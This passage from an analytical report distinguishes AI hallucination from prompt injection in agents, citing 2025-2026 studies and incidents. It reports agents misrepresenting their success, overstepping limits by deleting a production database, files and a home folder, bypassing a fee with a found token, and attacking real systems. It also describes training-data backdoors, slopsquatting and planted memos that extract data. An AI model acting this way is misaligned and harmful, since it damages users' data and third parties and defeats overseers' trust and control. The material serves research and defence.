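A more serious objection is that many hallucinations don't come from missing facts. In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and the model had to choose the other. They also asked about the relevant facts separately to see whether the model knew them. In a second version of the test, they put both scientists' profiles into the context.

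| Model and setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles in the context | Share of names-only errors where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
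| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

In most settings, more than half the errors occurred even though the model could state both relevant facts when asked directly. It got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of errors. Gemini helped write the questions, so it may not be fair to compare its low error rates with those of the other models, but the same pattern appears in every model family.

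Hu and colleagues think the models follow associations that are common in their training data and overlook the detail that decides the question. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, since the models made fewer when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

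The finding limits the birthday explanation more than the general theorem. In the first bound, *q* can be high for any reason, including that the model is bad at the task, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain the miscounted Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Still, the result means that even a model with no gaps in its knowledge would make some false statements.

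Hu and colleagues also tested models on 500 everyday scenarios in which the question itself contained the deciding fact. In one, about a toll refund, the payroll office scans receipts, the toll agency requires the original, and the user asks what to give to payroll. One model chose the original, which the user needed for the toll agency. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some of these errors are arguably misjudgments rather than hallucinations, since the model made a bad choice without inventing anything.

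### Causes at run time

Training alone can't explain hallucination, because the same trained model hallucinates more or less often depending on how someone runs it. With low thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made almost four times as many errors about scientists as it did with high thinking. It made almost none when the scientists' profiles were in its context.

Long contexts make errors more likely. Mohsin and colleagues argue that models can use much less text effectively than they nominally accept, and they give several reasons. Training includes relatively few very long texts, so the model gets little practice with late positions. The signals that mark a token's position become harder to tell apart over long distances. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens, so a relevant passage has to stand out more as the text grows. Lin and colleagues add that agents with very long inputs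 may rely too heavily on the most recent tokens and violate preferences the user stated earlier. If the payroll assistant found the accountant's address in its second step, it might not use it in its eightieth, even though the address is still in the context.

Sometimes the information really is gone, because the software has replaced a long history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. According to *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier repair failed. In OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier text. A summary could also drop the accountant's address, or an instruction never to send payroll data to a new recipient without asking. Losing an instruction isn't itself a hallucination, but the model may fill the gap with something plausible, such as an approval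 that nobody gave.

Chance also plays a part. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives the right address a 90% chance and a wrong one 10%, about one run in ten will use the wrong address. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Mohsin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because lowering the temperature makes text more accurate but also more repetitive. If the wrong address is the most likely one, the model will make the same mistake nearly every time at a low temperature.

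Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of this inconsistency. It repeats easy questions under identical conditions and measures how often a model gets them right every time. The best model scored 92.4% in December 2026. Small inconsistencies add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step independently had a 1% chance of an invented detail, a 100-step task would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Some of those details would be harmless, and the agent might correct others.

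### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Some kinds of hallucination have nearly disappeared. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский from November 2026, describes a Stanford study of how models' known weaknesses have changed over time. The newest models almost never cite papers that don't exist, once a well-known fault of chatbots. Nearly half the weaknesses in the study disappeared, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them.

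Errors about obscure facts remain common. On the test by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best results at its highest setting, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). That means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it didn't get right, and declined or only partly answered about 9%.

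Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that weren't correct. For Fable 5.2, the figures above imply a rate of roughly 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%, which means that when they didn't answer correctly, they nearly always declined or gave a partial answer. The next lowest rate was 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, judging by its name. A model that knows very little can do well on this measure if it declines often enough. For a company choosing a model for its payroll assistant, a low rate may matter more than a high score, because the model's general knowledge won't include the address of the company's accountant.

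The test has no tools, so it can't measure how often agents invent tool calls. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, has figures for this from April 2026. Anthropic gave the model 500 prompts that called for tools it didn't have, such as a database or a way to read files, and another 500 that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled blanks. Mythos Preview hallucinated in 15.2% of the cases with missing tools and 6.2% of those with missing material.

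Earlier models hallucinated much more often when tools were missing, Claude Opus 4.6 in 74% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 65%. They often wrote out both a tool call and a made-up result, whereas Mythos Preview pointed out that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative. Anthropic designed every prompt to invite this mistake, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. But an agent can easily face the same problem when its connection to the mail server fails or a manager forgets to attach a file.

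## How a hallucinating agent causes harm without an attacker

A hallucination does no damage while it is only text. In version B of the payroll leak, the assistant also had to put the made-up address into a tool call, the company's settings had to allow that call, and nobody could be checking the address. The general argument has four premises:

1. A language model can produce a false statement that nobody planted.
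2. An agent can use that statement in a tool call, either as an argument or as its reason for making the call.
3. The agent's permissions allow the call, so the software runs it.
4. Nothing checks the statement against the facts before the call takes effect.

If all four conditions hold in the same task, and the false detail changes what the call does, the agent can disclose, alter or destroy sensitive data without an attacker. Such harm is possible, but it may not be common. A company that buys a model can do little to stop it from sometimes producing falsehoods, but it controls what the agent may do and who checks its work.

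### Objections to the premises

The first premise requires only an occasional falsehood. Newer models invent citations and tool results much less often than older ones did, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls per request still has many chances to do so.

Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real-world sessions with coding agents for the AI oversight lab Transluce. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions, or roughly 170. Some claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it had not. This isn't a clean measure of hallucination, though. In one session the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted, even though its reasoning had mentioned the deletion. That looks more like overselling than guessing, but a user who relied on the report would have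 been misled either way.

Software rejects many hallucinated calls, such as calls to invented tools, but this is a limited objection to the second premise because the checks catch only errors of form. They don't stop a call with a made-up address in the right format, or one whose arguments are all correct but whose justification is false. If the payroll assistant has noted an approval that the manager never gave, the resulting email may have a real recipient and the right attachment, and be wrong only because nobody approved it.

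Broad permissions can make the harm worse, but they aren't its only cause. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the access and powers its task needs, which limits the damage. An assistant that can open only the March payroll file can't leak the whole personnel folder. But the task still requires it to read that file and send it to an outside address, and those two powers are enough for the leak. Companies also don't always know what access they have given, as the PocketOS case below illustrates.

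A company could have a person approve every outgoing message, which works if that person can recognise the error. But an address built from the accountant's name and firm will look right to most office managers. To notice the difference, they would have to look up the real address, and keep doing so even after fifty correct ones in a row.

### Whether agents recover from a false step

An agent sees the result of each tool call before it makes the next one, so it might catch its own mistakes. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine models in *More Vulnerable than You Think*. They took records of agents working through tasks with online tools, cut each record off partway, added a hallucinated tool call as the latest step, and had the agent continue from there. The inserted call used the wrong tool, left an argument empty, or gave an argument the wrong name or value. They then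 compared how many tasks the agents completed with and without the false step.

The table shows the results for two of the four errors. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Tasks completed without and with a wrong tool | Tasks completed without and with a wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2%; 82.3% | 74.2%; 71.8% |
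| GPT-4o-mini | 82.1%; 79.6% | 74.2%; 69.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.2%; 74.8% | 73.1%; 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.2%; 69.5% | 61.7%; 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 73.1%; 73.1% | 62.7%; 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 75.5%; 61.1% | 63.7%; 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 81.8%; 72.9% | 81.2%; 70.6% |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 71.9%; 64.4% | 69.3%; 46.0% |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 75.3%; 70.7% | 70.8%; 50.5% |

For every model except the smaller Llama, passing a wrong value to a tool did more damage than choosing the wrong tool. This is probably because a wrong tool tends to return something obviously useless, while a wrong value returns a normal-looking answer about the wrong thing. Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tended to rely on such answers and continue. The mail assistant has the same problem when the server accepts its message, because a successful delivery looks the same whether or not the address is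 correct.

Larger models did not necessarily recover better from wrong values. When an argument was empty, the larger Qwen model lost almost nothing, while the smaller one lost about five percentage points. When a value was wrong, both lost about 13 points. Xiong and colleagues think empty arguments and wrong names are failures to follow the required format, which larger models handle better, whereas a wrong value is a failure of reasoning.

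The results are less bleak than the paper's text suggests. The text says that most errors involving arguments cut completion by over 12 points, but the paper's figures show this in only 8 of 27 cases. GPT-4o lost no more than 3.4 points with any of the four errors. All these models are old now, and current ones may well recover better. The researchers also wrote the false steps themselves, and an agent may be better or worse at spotting its own mistakes.

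A more basic limit of recovery is that it can't undo a leak. The test counted an agent as successful if it finished the task. By that standard, an assistant that emailed the payroll file to a stranger, noticed, and then emailed it to the accountant would have recovered fully, even though it had leaked the file.

### Disclosure: wrong advice at Meta

An agent can expose data without sending it anywhere. In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The AI Incident Database's *Meta Internal AI Agent Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the advice was inaccurate and that, after an employee followed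 it, company and user data were open for nearly two hours to employees not authorised to see them. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

An employee, not the agent, opened up the data using their own access, so restricting the agent's access would not have prevented it. The same thing could happen with an assistant that can only read and answer. The four-premise argument still works, with a person using their own permissions to take the action instead of a tool call. The employee could have checked the advice first, but people often ask for technical advice because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice when the advice is wrong.

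Two things went wrong at Meta, for different reasons. Posting without approval was a misjudgment, since the engineer had asked for an analysis, not a public reply. The bad advice may have been a hallucination, such as a setting that doesn't work the way the agent claimed, or an ordinary mistake from misunderstanding the system. The word "inaccurate" fits both. The bad advice mattered more than the unapproved post. If the agent had waited for approval, the engineer might have caught the error but might equally have passed it on. There is no mention of planted text in either account.

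Agents also disclose data directly when nobody is attacking them. In the joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, some agents passed on access tokens and risk flags. These were misjudgments rather than hallucinations, because the information was accurate but went to the wrong people. The invented "angsana" addresses were hallucinations. A company that counted only hallucinations would therefore miss many of the leaks that happen without an attacker.

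### Alteration: an invented homicide tip

Altering data includes adding false entries to records. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 added, or nearly added, a false entry to the Philadelphia police's records. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips from the public.

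The model filled in the form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch. According to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the website contained no description of a perpetrator, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

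The case fits the four premises closely. The model produced a false statement that nobody had planted and submitted it through a form. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Nobody at Anthropic checked the text before the model submitted it, and the company didn't discover the submission until September 28, more than two months later.

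The police department's handling of tips prevented further harm. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached the centre that vets such reports. Police found no sign of a breach or compromised data. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist. The incident shows how an agent can act on something it made up and affect people outside the company running it.

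Hallucination is less clearly the right diagnosis. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. If so, the model wrote the tip much as it might write sample text for a form on a practice website. The tip still meets the definition of hallucination, because it was plausible and false and no attacker planted it. The serious error, however, was submitting it to a real police department. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies the incident as submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

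Misjudgment therefore better describes the main fault, though the loose instructions contributed. A rule against submitting forms on live websites would have helped, but making the model more accurate about facts probably would not have, because the task called for made-up examples. Anthropic shut down the test, added a validation step for future ones, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring could catch such behaviour.

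### Loss: Gemini CLI and Codex

The clearest case of hallucination comes from Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new one. An account in the AI Incident Database describes the sequence:

1. The agent correctly pointed out that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
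2. It ran the command to create the folder. The command failed, so the folder never existed.
3. The agent carried on as though the command had succeeded, and moved the files to the missing folder.

When a program moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it may give the file that folder's name. The next file moved the same way then replaces the first. This could explain why files disappeared instead of ending up in the wrong place.

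The agent gave a similar explanation in a later message to the user, which is quoted in a discussion of anuraag2601's post *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. It wrote that it had misread its move commands as successful and that the files had gone to an unknown location. The agent could not search for them because its security settings confined it to the project folder. Those settings did not protect the files inside that folder.

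This is the same kind of error as in the *MIRAGE-Bench* test, where an agent sent one colleague's password to another after a click failed. In both cases, the agent acted on a result it hadn't obtained. Misjudgment played little part, since the plan was sensible and would have worked if the folder had existed. Excessive access isn't a convincing explanation either, because the agent needed permission to move files in order to reorganise them. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the harm.

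Official records can blur the difference between an agent's own error and a security flaw. *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, combines Gupta's lost files with a security flaw in the same product. Gemini CLI didn't properly validate commands, which could let someone extract data unnoticed. The entry's machine-written summary presents both as one set of problems that Google patched. But Gupta lost files without anyone exploiting a flaw, and better protection against malicious commands would not have helped the agent detect that its folder was missing.

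A similar failure occurred a year later in OpenAI's Codex. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux described an investigation into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In most of these cases, the model had tried to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then accidentally deleted the personal folder, which Sottiaux called an honest mistake.

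The model probably treated HOME as the temporary folder when it still pointed to the user's files, which would make this similar to the Gemini case. Access mattered more here, however. The deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access and turned off both its automatic review and its sandbox, which confines an agent to a limited part of the computer. Inside a sandbox, the same mistaken command would have had much less to delete than the user's whole personal folder.

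### Loss: the PocketOS database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car-rental businesses. The agent deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026).

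The agent was supposed to be working on the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. According to Crane's explanation, summarised in The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026), the agent ran into a mismatch between access credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token, a kind of digital key, that it had found while working. PocketOS had not realised that this token allowed such deletions. LatestLY reports that staging and the live system shared the volume, and that the agent misunderstood how far its action would reach.

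Some PocketOS customers lost access to reservations and customer records, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. Railway later recovered the data. Its founder, Jake Cooper, said the deletion had gone through an outdated part of Railway's interface, which the company had since patched.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without permission, and had not understood the command. If that is accurate, the agent's assumption that the deletion would affect only staging was a hallucination. But its explanation is weak evidence, because agents can misreport what they have done. The Verge advises treating details that come from the chatbot skeptically.

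The misjudgment is easier to establish because it doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. Even if the volume had contained only test data, deleting it would have been a drastic response to a credential problem. Nobody had told the agent to delete it, and the agent could have stopped and asked. Anthropic found the same tendency in several incidents it disclosed in October 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's description of "persistence", in which Claude meets an obstacle and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. No attacker prompted the model to do this, and it could have done so without believing anything false.

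Excessive access determined how bad the PocketOS incident became. The AI Incident Database describes the token as broadly scoped, meaning it allowed far more than the task required. If the token had been limited to staging, or if staging hadn't shared a volume with the live system, the same bad decision would have destroyed only some test data. VPN Central also considers the access, the weak approval steps and the backup design a bigger failure than the agent's action. That seems right. The agent admitted to guessing, and hallucination may have contributed, but PocketOS is a poor example of a disaster caused by hallucination.

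### Errors that nobody aimed

A remaining objection is that most hallucinated details should be harmless, because a hallucination has no aim, whereas an attacker chooses a valuable target and sends the data to someone who will exploit it.

Xiong and colleagues also attacked their nine models by planting text in a tool's response. Attempts to steal user data succeeded 86.0% of the time against GPT-4o and between 77.8% and 98.8% of the time across all nine. GPT-4o completed almost as many tasks as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. No one would expect accidental errors to extract a chosen piece of data nearly as reliably as these attacks did, although current models resist such attacks much better.

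However, a model makes up what is plausible, so its errors tend to fall close to the truth, as the "angsana" addresses did, rather than at random as the objection assumes. The user has also already directed the agent to the valuable data, so the agent doesn't have to find it by chance. The office manager picked out the payroll file and asked the assistant to send it, so only the recipient was left to get wrong. Gupta likewise told Gemini CLI which files to move.

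An agent that performs enough tasks can reach even an improbable target. Anthropic's test picked web pages at random and still reached a homicide tip line, although most web pages have nothing to do with murder. An attack requires an attacker, but an agent can make an error of its own during any ordinary task. Whether errors or attacks do more harm on average depends on how often each happens, which matters when a company chooses its safeguards.

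The strength of the objection also depends on the type of harm. It is strongest for disclosure, because the damage depends on who receives the data. Meta's user data became visible to other Meta employees, who had less reason to misuse it than a thief would. Intent matters less for alteration, though a fraudster would choose a more profitable false entry than a made-up sighting. Intent hardly matters for loss. Gupta's files were gone even though nobody wanted that, and the car-rental companies couldn't see their reservations, regardless of what the agent had been trying to do.

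## Cases that fit neither definition cleanly

The two versions of the payroll leak are easy to tell apart because each has a single cause. Many real failures are harder to classify. It helps to ask whether anyone intended the harm and whether its cause entered through the model's training data, its context, or neither.

In an ordinary prompt injection, an attacker deliberately causes harm through the model's context. In an ordinary hallucination, nobody intends harm, and the cause comes from neither the context nor training, because the model makes up the false detail itself. Training shapes everything a model does, including its tendency to guess, so it counts as the source only if particular material in the training data taught the model the harmful behaviour.

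### Data poisoning

Companies train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model misbehaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain trigger appears in the model's input.

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to compromise a model. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document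 began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Reaching 0.1% would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

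A model that writes gibberish doesn't leak anything, though, and Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. They trained three small models on data containing 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer.

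One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request at Anthropic. The table shows, for each trigger, how often the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger: file path | Trigger: rare characters |
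|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. The largest model still sometimes produced the command when poisoned data made up only 0.0005% of its training data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study's 250 documents.

When a backdoor's trigger is a file path, nothing in the agent's context comes from an attacker. Someone reading the log would see a normal request followed by a command nobody had asked for, and could easily mistake it for a hallucination. But an attacker chose that command and controls the script it downloads. This isn't a prompt injection either, because the model learned the behaviour before the task began rather than from text in its context. Wang and colleagues list poisoned training data as a supply-chain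 form of prompt injection, but keeping untrusted content out of the context, which stops an injection, does nothing about this backdoor.

An attacker can also poison a model after pretraining. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model that, after further training on poisoned examples, looks up a user's stored information and sends it out in what appears to be a search query.

### Package names that models invent

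Most software relies on packages, ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Models sometimes write code that calls for a package that doesn't exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker questions a model until it invents such a name, then publishes malware under that name. The next developer or agent to install the package at a model's suggestion will run the attacker's code.

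Spracklen and colleagues measured the baseline rate of invented packages in 576,000 code samples from 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, with the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 4.80%. These are corrected figures from November 2026, about a fifth lower than Churilov's first ones, which included some correct references to real packages miscounted as inventions.

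The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models' rates have barely improved, although the best open models have caught up. Small models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Neither figure measures how often an agent would install an invented package, since an agent can look up the name first.

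All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. If the registry allows an attacker to register one of these, a single package could reach users of several companies' models. So far attackers seem slow to register invented names. Of 2,282 names that didn't exist when a model made them up, someone registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages carried malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect people. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

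*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the names small models invented in its tests already existed on PyPI, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This is compatible with Churilov's very different figure, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model wrote it.

Slopsquatting combines a hallucination with an attack. The model invents a package name on its own, and an attacker then registers malware under that name without sending the model any text. Neither step alone explains the infection. If the model hadn't invented the name, the malware would probably have sat unused, and if nobody had registered the name, the installation would have failed with an error.

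### False facts with no instruction

Suppose the supplier's email to the payroll company contains no instructions, only a passing mention that the accountant has moved to a new firm, with a new address that belongs to a criminal. When the office manager asks the assistant to send the March file to the accountant, the assistant finds this address and sends the file there.

*SPA* (2026), a paper on protecting agents that work across many requests, describes a version of the same attack in which the agent follows the steps the user intended but sends the money to a bank account the attacker chose.

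When an attacker plants a falsehood that misleads an agent, the agent isn't hallucinating, but specialists disagree about whether the attack is prompt injection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses a separate category, "judgment manipulation", for adversarial content that sways an agent's decisions without giving it an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) defines indirect prompt injection more broadly, with planted instructions as only its most typical form. OpenAI also uses the term broadly. One of its examples of prompt injection is an email whose misinformation tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

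The difference does not matter to the victim. Criminals already send human staff false changes of bank details, and OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering. The narrower definition is more useful, however, for choosing a defence. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that a model trained to separate instructions from data may still accept a false claim as evidence. Software that compares the agent's actions with the user's request can also miss the attack, because the agent calls a tool that the task needs, and the attacker's value appears only after the agent has read the document.

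### A false reason to disclose

An attacker can also leave the task unchanged but give the agent a reason to include more data than the task needs. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested this with invented customer profiles. The model had to draft a tool call for a product offer. Its context contained the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which it was not authorized to pass on. A planted memo claimed that the company's launch review required these details.

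The study combined six levels of pressure with four privacy policies. At the lowest level, there was no memo, only empty fields for the customer's details. At the highest, the memo cited a compliance lead who had supposedly overridden the rules. The weakest policy had no privacy rule, and the strictest banned the disclosure regardless of any memo. Each of five models went through all 24 combinations once, for a total of 120 sessions.

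The models put protected data into the tool call in 60 of the 120 sessions. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's rate is probably too low, because ten of its 24 responses contained no readable tool call and were counted as safe. Five of the other 14 (36%) disclosed protected data. Overall, disclosure fell from 66.7% of sessions under the weakest policy to 26.7% under the strictest. All the data were synthetic, and none of the tool calls ran.

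Dong and colleagues do not report the disclosure rate at the lowest level of pressure, where sessions had no memo, but their other results limit what it could be. Both DeepSeek models disclosed data in all six of their sessions under the weakest policy, and one session in each six had no memo, so at least 2 of the 20 sessions without a memo led to disclosure. Three other combinations of model and policy produced no disclosures at any level of pressure, so at most 17 of the 20 did. The rate is therefore between 10% and 85%.

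That range is too wide to show how much the memo mattered, but at least two disclosures happened with no attacker's text in the context. In those two sessions, the model had empty fields, data that fitted them and no rule against filling them in, so it seems harsh to call even those disclosures misjudgments. Where the memo caused the disclosure, the case is a prompt injection, because the model followed an attacker's instruction about what to include, even though it continued the user's task.

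### Harmless text obeyed by accident

A company's old installation guide for a software project might tell developers to delete the existing data folder first. That was good advice when the folder held only sample data, but the folder now holds customer records. An agent that follows the guide will destroy those records, although whoever wrote it meant no harm.

*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested hostile instructions in guides like this one. Agents with broad access trusted the guides and followed their instructions and links without asking the user. According to the paper, this happens because agents can't distinguish benign from hostile intent. If so, they would probably follow an honest mistake just as readily.

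As with the leftover line in the supplier's email, there is no attacker, so this isn't prompt injection. It isn't hallucination either, because the instruction was in the guide.

### A false premise supplied in good faith

During security tests in 2026, several of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had left the internet connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew.

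Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of the incidents on July 30. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package, so it published malware on PyPI under that name, much as a slopsquatter would, and fifteen real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

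In July, Anthropic said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. It considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). On this account, the harm came from a false statement that the operator had supplied in the context in good faith, so the models had neither followed an attacker's instructions nor made up the statement themselves.

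In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now said the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

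Some of the evidence against Mythos 5 came from reruns, in which researchers restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the edited evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw individual results from the incident, without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had added false arguments of its own, such as treating the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged them.

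The other models reasoned differently. Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company and assumed without checking that the exercise covered it. The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which never described its surroundings as a simulation. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the sanctioned exercise in 87% of its reasoning. It had first tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from doing so.

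The September explanation is more convincing because it relies on experiments as well as what the models wrote. The false premise is still relevant. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. The prompt and the open connection probably explain how the models came to attack real systems. Misjudgment better explains why some of them carried on despite the evidence, with some invented justification in Mythos 5's case.

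### Mistakes saved to memory

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Anthropic told NIST that an agent can save a mistaken inference or an outdated fact in these notes and treat it as settled from then on. The payroll assistant might guess the accountant's address in March and save it as a contact. In April it copies the address correctly from its contacts, so April's context alone shows no error, even though the assistant hallucinated the address in March.

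An attacker can produce the same result by putting misleading content in a document that the agent then saves to its notes. Anthropic warns that this may be hard to catch. Any scan of incoming content happens when the agent first reads the document, and by the time the agent acts, it appears to be reasoning normally from notes it trusts.

The classification therefore depends on how the address got into the notes. The leak began with a hallucination if the assistant made the address up, and with an attack if it came from a criminal's email. The notes may also have been accurate at first, if the address was correct in March and the accountant has changed it since.

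### Misjudgment

In a misjudgment, an agent does harm with no attacker and no false statement involved. In all three examples Anthropic gave NIST, the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the user's goal.

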